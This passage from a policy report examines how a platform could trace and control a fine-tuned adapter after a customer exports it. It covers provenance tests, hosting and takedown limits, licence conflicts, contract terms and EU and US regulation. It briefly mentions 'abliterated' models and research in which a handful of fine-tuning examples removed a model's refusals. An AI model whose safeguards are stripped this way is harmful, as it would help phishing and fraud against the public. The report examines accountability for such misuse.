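A platform would have to keep its adapters to use this method. Storing 100,000 adapters of 84 megabytes each takes 8.4 terabytes, which is affordable, but some customers will want the platform to delete theirs. The platform would also need to know how similar unrelated adapters usually are before it accused anyone, because two retailers that tuned the same model on support tickets may have changed it in similar ways.

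#### Tests that use only a model's answers

Often the investigator can't get the weights because the suspicious model runs behind a website. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a test for this case. The investigator gives the same prompts to the suspicious model, its suspected parent and several unrelated models, and counts how often the answers agree. If the suspicious model agrees with the suspected parent on 60 of 100 prompts and with the closest unrelated model on 35, it probably derives from that parent.

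In trials with more than 600 models, the largest of which had 4 billion parameters, the test found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derived. A platform looking for one of its adapters would have to include the public base model in the comparison, since every model tuned from Llama will match Llama's outputs more often than Qwen's.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on the order of the training data. Language models tend to memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from earlier. If a developer shuffled its data at random, an unrelated model's memorization should not follow that order. The researchers tested more than 40 models tuned from the open Pythia and OLMo models. For all but six, the chance of an unrelated model showing such a strong pattern was around one in 100 million or less.

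This is impressive evidence about a base model's origin, but a platform would struggle to use it for adapters. The platform would need the customer's training data in its original order, and a small dataset, such as a few thousand support tickets, may leave too faint a trace to detect. The tests are also fairly expensive because they need either a lot of text from the suspect model or several retrained models for comparison.

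### Who can act on a match

None of these tools disables a model. If the platform proves that the phishing model came from a particular customer, it can ban and report the customer, but existing copies will keep working. To stop a copy from running or spreading, the platform needs help from whoever controls the machine that stores or runs it.

A standard from OPAQUE, a security company, would give a model's owner more control. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that the standard keeps weights encrypted until the hardware proves it is approved, and lets the owner withdraw access later. The public demonstration used synthetic evidence rather than evidence from real chips. Delivering adapters this way would also take away much of the portability that customers want from export.

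Model hubs are the most obvious place to look for ordinary adapters. Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models, and Thinking Machines Lab's documentation directs Tinker customers to instructions for publishing their adapters there. A hub has the file, so it can compare hashes, run derivation tests and delete the page. It can also identify the account that uploaded the file.

A hub may choose not to remove a model even when it can. Hugging Face hosts the thousands of "abliterated" models mentioned in section 4, some of which have legitimate uses, such as security research. If a platform reports an adapter only because it no longer refuses harmful requests, the hub may therefore leave it up. The platform has a better case if it can show that the adapter was trained for phishing.

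An inference company that accepts uploaded adapters has more control than a hub, because it also runs the model. Cloudflare's *Fine-tunes* describes how customers of one such service, Workers AI, upload a LoRA adapter that Cloudflare runs with its own copy of a base model. The adapter stays separate from the base weights, so the company could compare it directly with a list of known harmful adapters. It could also filter requests and answers, limit the number of requests, or suspend the account.

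On that page, Cloudflare doesn't describe any inspection of uploaded adapters or set specific rules for what they may do, though customers still have to follow its general terms. A platform that wanted Cloudflare to block a harmful adapter would probably have to report it through the ordinary abuse process, with enough evidence for staff to act.

These controls work only while the adapter runs on the host's machines. If Cloudflare suspended the phishing customer, that customer could move the original file to a rented server, though this would take some time and money.

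A shared list of hashes would help hosts act faster. A platform that banned a customer for training a phishing model could send the adapter's hash to hubs and inference companies, which could block exact copies automatically. The list would reveal nothing about the customer's data. But someone would have to decide which adapters belonged on it and handle appeals, and a false entry could block a legitimate product on several services.

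### Civitai and models of real people

Civitai, a website for sharing image models and adapters, offers a practical test of what removal can achieve. Many of the models and adapters reproduce a style, a character or a person. Users can also train an adapter on the site and download it. Civitai has acted as a fine-tuning platform, a hub and an inference company, which gave it more control over image models than most platforms have over language models.

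*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study by researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, found nearly 35,000 downloadable models that imitated real people, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the models depicted women. Making one could take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a home computer.

Those figures average about 430 downloads per model. Some people will have downloaded the same model twice, and the most popular models probably account for much of the total. Even so, many private copies of a typical model are likely to exist by the time a site deletes it.

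In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models and images of real people. It had allowed such models as long as users didn't make sexual images with them, a rule many people ignored. The ban removed the models from the site where most people looked for them and stopped Civitai from generating pictures with them.

Civitai's ban on models of real people didn't remove the copies. In July 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that users had reuploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. That count includes only what reporters could find on one public site. The ban still made the models harder to use, because people had to search for reuploaded files instead of finding them on the most popular site and running them with a click, but nobody has measured how many people gave up.

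Some of this applies directly to language models. A language adapter is also a small file that works with a public base model, and deleting it from one hub leaves every other copy in place. Pressure from payment companies could also affect a fine-tuning platform, which needs to charge its customers.

A harmful language adapter is much harder to recognise than a harmful image adapter. An adapter that imitates an actress usually comes with her name or sample pictures, and one generated image is enough to confirm what it does. The phishing adapter could have a dull name and answer ordinary questions well, so a moderator would have to test it to learn its purpose. The actress can also recognise herself and ask a site to remove the model, while someone who receives a phishing email sees only the email and can't tell which adapter generated it.

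## Licences, contracts and regulation after export

If a platform matches the phishing model to one of its customers, it can't disable the downloaded copies, but the customer may have broken the base model's licence, the contract with the platform and the criminal law.

| Source of the obligation | Whom it binds | What still applies after download | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's licence | Anyone who copies or shares the base model, and often anyone who shares a tuned version | Duties to pass on terms, and any limits on use | The model developer |
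| Platform's contract | The customer who accepted it | Terms on ownership, compensation and downloaded models | The platform |
| Public law | Anyone whose conduct it covers | All of it | Regulators, prosecutors and sometimes victims |

If a customer posts the adapter to a public library, the people who download it there have not agreed to the platform's terms, so the platform can enforce them only against the customer.

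### What base licences require

Apache 2.0 is an open-source software licence that many developers use for models. It doesn't limit what people do with the work, and its copyright permission is perpetual and irrevocable. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 incorporates a use policy that forbids uses such as malware and fraud. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out also need a separate licence from Meta.

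Google released Gemma 3 under its own terms, which include a list of prohibited uses. Gemma 4 uses Apache 2.0, according to an *Interconnects* article on PodRocket. A customer with a Gemma adapter therefore needs to know which generation it was trained on.

| | Apache 2.0, including Gemma 4 | Llama 3.1 licence | Google's terms for Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | None | Meta's use policy | Google's prohibited use policy |
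| What to pass on when sharing | The licence, existing notices and a note on changed files | The licence, a notice and the words "Built with Llama"; a tuned model's name must start with "Llama" | The terms, with the use limits written into an enforceable agreement |
| Termination | Only the patent permission ends, if the holder sues over patents in the work | Meta can terminate for breach; the holder must then delete the model | Google can terminate for breach; the holder must then delete the model and anything derived from it |
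| Right to restrict use remotely | None | None | Google reserves one |

For Gemma weights on someone else's server, Google's right of remote restriction amounts to a demand that the holder stop.

It's less clear how these duties apply to an adapter on its own. A merged model contains the base weights in altered form, so the licence plainly covers it, but an adapter contains none of them. Google's Gemma 3 terms deal with this by defining derived models very broadly, and Meta's naming rule covers any model made by fine-tuning Llama. Apache 2.0 refers to "derivative works", a copyright term that courts have yet to apply to adapters. The retailer can avoid the question by putting a copy of the base licence in the adapter's folder.

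Tencent does something similar with InstantMesh, an Apache-licensed model that it redistributes. In the licence file, Tencent says it may have modified the model, claims copyright in any modifications and reproduces the Apache terms.

A developer can sue a licensee for breach of contract. It may also have a copyright claim, which it could bring even against people who never agreed to the licence. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source software licence can infringe copyright. But US copyright protects only human authorship, and model weights are the output of a training run. If weights turn out not to qualify, a developer will have little legal recourse against someone who received the model from a third party.

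Licences with use limits are becoming more common again. Florian Brand of Prime Intellect tells Lambert (2026), in *Interconnects*, that developers switched to open licences after DeepSeek released R1 in 2025, and are now switching to licences that require a share of revenue. Amazon released its Ergo model on 1 December under such a licence, with an additional use policy. Brand doubts that the revenue will justify the legal work for Amazon and its customers.

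### Whether Inkling's use policy binds anyone

Thinking Machines Lab lists Inkling's licence as Apache 2.0 in the model card, which doesn't mention a use policy. But the company published its Model Acceptable Use Policy on the day of the release. Under that policy, anyone who accesses, downloads or uses the weights or "any modified version" agrees to be bound by its terms.

The policy's conflict with Apache 2.0 matters more for uses that may be lawful, because most of what the policy forbids, such as phishing, is illegal anyway. For example, the policy bans automated decisions that affect a person's rights, including financial ones. A retailer whose Inkling chatbot rejected refund claims without human review might break that rule, even though the licence allows any use.

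The legal question is whether a developer can give everyone irrevocable permission to use a model for any purpose and still enforce a list of prohibited uses.

A user who raised this on Hugging Face thought the policy did apply to the weights, and argued that anyone who shares a tuned version therefore has to pass the policy on as a mandatory addition to the Apache licence. The user asked the company either to announce the extra terms clearly, perhaps in the "NOTICE" file that Apache 2.0 provides for, or to stop calling the licence Apache. A notice file would warn people, but under Apache 2.0 it is for information only and can't modify the licence.

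A user called xlr8harder took the opposite view and published an independent mirror of Inkling's weights with the full Apache licence attached. According to the mirror's description, the policy is not part of that licence or a condition of using the copy. The description leaves open whether someone might have a separate agreement with Thinking Machines Lab. It also says the original repository had no licence or notice file when xlr8harder copied it.

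The missing file is a common problem. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* describes research by Jewitt and colleagues on "permissive washing", their term for labelling a model as free to use without including the legal documents that permit that use. Here, though, the company named the licence in its model card, which is good evidence of the rights it meant to grant.

The day after Inkling's release, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, also described it as Apache-licensed and didn't mention the policy, perhaps only because he hadn't noticed it.

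#### Which reading is stronger

The Apache reading looks stronger for someone who only downloads the weights from Hugging Face. A contract needs agreement, and on Hugging Face the policy appears only as a link labelled "Acceptable Use" in a row of links to documentation and other versions of the model. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a US appeals court refused to hold a shopper to terms that the retailer had merely linked from its web pages. The policy also makes an exception where the company has "otherwise agreed in writing", and a downloader could argue that the Apache licence is such an agreement.

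A Tinker customer is in a weaker position because they have accepted a contract with the company and have a continuing relationship with it. The model policy is also meant to override the service terms on the use of Inkling's weights. The customer could reply that the January terms have an entire-agreement clause and don't mention the policy, which came out six months later.

Open-source lawyers have dealt with contradictory licences before. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends open-source licences, describes publishers who released software under version 2 of the GPL, another common licence, but added restrictions it didn't allow. Users had to follow the strictest reading. Version 3 of the GPL lets recipients remove such restrictions, but Apache 2.0 has no equivalent clause. A cautious business would therefore follow Inkling's policy or get a written answer from the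 company.

Thinking Machines Lab doesn't appear to have clarified the point. It had not replied in the Hugging Face discussion by 17 July, and its 30 July card for Inkling-Small again listed Apache 2.0 without mentioning the policy. In late August, Dell's *thinkingmachines/Inkling-NVFP4* page for customers who run the model on Dell servers still showed the Apache label above the "Acceptable Use" link. In December, Lambert described Thinking Machines Lab's licences as "really open".

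A third document, the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement, governs use of Inkling through NVIDIA's own service (NVIDIA, 2026). NVIDIA lists Apache 2.0 as additional information and the Thinking Machines policy only as a reference. The agreement also governs downloads from NVIDIA's model catalogue, so two people with identical weights may have accepted different terms.

A licence written for models could prevent some of this confusion. *For Approval* is an August 2026 request for the Open Source Initiative to approve one such licence, OpenMDW. Its permissions cover only the materials a developer provides under it, and a file that comes with a different licence keeps that licence. This makes it clearer which terms apply to each file, but a developer could still publish a conflicting policy on its website.

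### What Tinker's contract can still do

Under its service terms, Thinking Machines Lab keeps ownership of its base models but "does not claim ownership" of a customer's changes to them. This is weaker than promising that the customer owns the changes. If nobody can own copyright in weights, the retailer's best protection for its adapter may be secrecy.

Under Tinker's terms, other developers keep ownership of their base models, and the customer is responsible for complying with their licences. Thinking Machines Lab is not a party to those licences, so it can't enforce Meta's licence, for example, on Meta's behalf. But breaking another company's terms also violates Tinker's acceptable use policy, which gives Thinking Machines Lab grounds to close the customer's account.

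Tinker's terms allow customers to use a downloaded model in their own environment for "lawful purposes", which is probably the most important clause after export. The acceptable use policy restricts use of the service and of "Customer Content", which includes prompts, training data and the service's answers. The contract lists downloadable weights separately from Customer Content, suggesting that the policy doesn't directly cover the output of an exported adapter running on someone else's server. Using the adapter for phishing would still break the lawful-purposes clause. Customers also promise not to use Tinker to develop a model that violates the law or other people's rights, so training an adapter for phishing arguably breaks the contract even before the adapter is downloaded.

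#### Indemnity

Tinker customers agree to indemnify Thinking Machines Lab, meaning they promise to cover its losses on claims that arise from their use of the service, including their fine-tuning of models, or from their breaches of the agreement. If a victim of the phishing emails sued the company, it could require the customer to reimburse it. The wording is broad enough that the indemnity probably covers harm done after the download.

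The company makes no such promise in return. For most claims, its liability is capped at $100 or the customer's fees for the last 12 months, whichever is more. A retailer that had spent $4.40 on tuning Qwen3-8B could recover no more than $100 if the platform's mistake ruined its chatbot, barring exceptions such as gross negligence. The cap doesn't apply to the customer's indemnity.

Contractual liability gives an established business good reason to be careful. It does little to deter a criminal who signed up under a false name, because the company seeking damages would have to find that person, who would also need enough money to pay.

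#### Survival and enforcement

Tinker's survival clause preserves any provisions that "by their nature" are meant to continue after the agreement ends, rather than listing them as some contracts do. These should include the indemnity, the ownership terms and the limits on liability. The confidentiality clause has its own period of five years, or longer for trade secrets.

It is less clear that the lawful-purposes clause survives termination, because it is part of a permission the company grants while the agreement runs. The terms require a departing customer to stop using the service, but not to delete adapters it has already downloaded. Meta's licence does require deletion when the licence ends. A platform that wanted the same right would have to write it into its contract.

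The company cannot delete a downloaded adapter itself, so even a clear deletion clause would depend on the customer's cooperation or a legal order. Disputes over the company's terms go to confidential arbitration in San Francisco under California law. If the company discovered a breach, an arbitrator could award damages or perhaps order the customer to delete the adapter, but the company would need to go to court if the customer ignored the order. People who had copied the adapter would not be parties to the case.

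Snowflake keeps tuned weights in its own environment, so if a customer breaks the contract, it can cut off access to the model without going to court. The customer would then have to bring any claim. This also means that a customer could lose a legitimate chatbot in a dispute over an unpaid bill.

### The EU's one-third test

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. General-purpose models are those that can perform a wide range of tasks, and open-source ones are exempt from some of these duties. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model also becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification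 took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

A common estimate of training computation is

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For an 8-billion-parameter model that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the figures for Llama 3.1 8B, this gives

original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

one-third threshold: 2.4 × 10²³

tuning on 10 million tokens: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷

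The threshold is 500,000 times as large as the tuning job. That figure assumes six operations per parameter per token, but training an adapter takes about four, so the true gap is larger. To reach the threshold, a customer would have to train an adapter on 7.5 trillion tokens, which would cost $3.3 million at Tinker's price for Qwen3-8B, a similar model.

If the customer can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model's training took, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model, this is a third of 10²³ floating-point operations, or about 3.3 × 10²², which is still some 70,000 times the compute used in the fine-tuning job.

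By the same arithmetic, training Inkling took very roughly 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, since it uses 41 billion parameters per token and Willison reports that the company trained it on 45 trillion tokens. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its provider, including risk assessment and incident reporting. A better estimate could put Inkling on either side of that threshold. Someone tuning it would have to use about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations to become a provider as well, while a 10-million-token adapter takes 1.6 × 10¹⁸.

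Almost no exported adapter will make anyone a provider under this test. That is sensible for the retailer, which would otherwise have to produce regulatory paperwork for a chatbot that answers questions about returns. But the computing power used in fine-tuning is a poor measure of how many refusals a model loses. Qi and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals with a handful of examples, a job even further below the threshold than the retailer's. The Commission describes the test as indicative, so it could in principle treat a small but dangerous modification differently. Even a customer who crossed the threshold would have to document only the modification, unless the model posed systemic risk.

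#### Who counts as the modifier

The platform's machines do the training, but the customer chooses the data and decides how to use the result. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. A customer that ordered the training and published the model under its own brand would fit that definition. A platform that only ran the job probably wouldn't, although it would if it sold tuned models under its own name. The guidelines don't specifically address hosted fine-tuning, so a shared project, such as one where the platform's researchers design the training, could be harder to classify.

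Other parts of the Act apply regardless of the one-third test. For instance, shoppers in the EU who use the retailer's chatbot must generally be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine.

### US rules

No federal or state law in force in late 2026 appears to regulate hosted fine-tuning specifically or require every platform to verify its customers' identities. But some broader rules affect who can use these services.

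A platform can break sanctions law without intending to, and Tinker customers' statements about sanctions lists don't relieve Thinking Machines Lab of its own duty. Export controls can also apply. In May 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security warned cloud companies that they might need a licence to train models for customers based in China and certain other countries if they know the models will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

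The department had gone further in January 2024, when it proposed making US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large training runs. It didn't finalise that rule before the administration changed a year later.

A newer rule may come closer to customer identification. Lambert's programme notes link to two ChinaTalk articles from November 2026, "BIS Finally Takes a Stand" and "The Remote Access Rule Will Slow China's AI". "Remote access" usually means that a foreign company rents advanced chips in a data centre elsewhere instead of buying them. Hosted fine-tuning also lets customers use such chips remotely, so a platform with customers abroad should check whether the rule covers it and when it takes effect.

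California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes any fine-tuning the developer does on an earlier model. By the estimate above, training Inkling took about a ninth of that amount, and tuning it on support tickets would add almost nothing. The act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require platforms to identify their customers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers capable of training the biggest models, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

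A Texas law in force since January 2026 prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent of encouraging people to harm themselves or others, or to commit crimes. The state's attorney general can seek penalties against someone who trains an adapter for that purpose, even if their contract with the platform has ended. The law could also apply to someone else who downloads the adapter from a public library and uses it for the same purpose.
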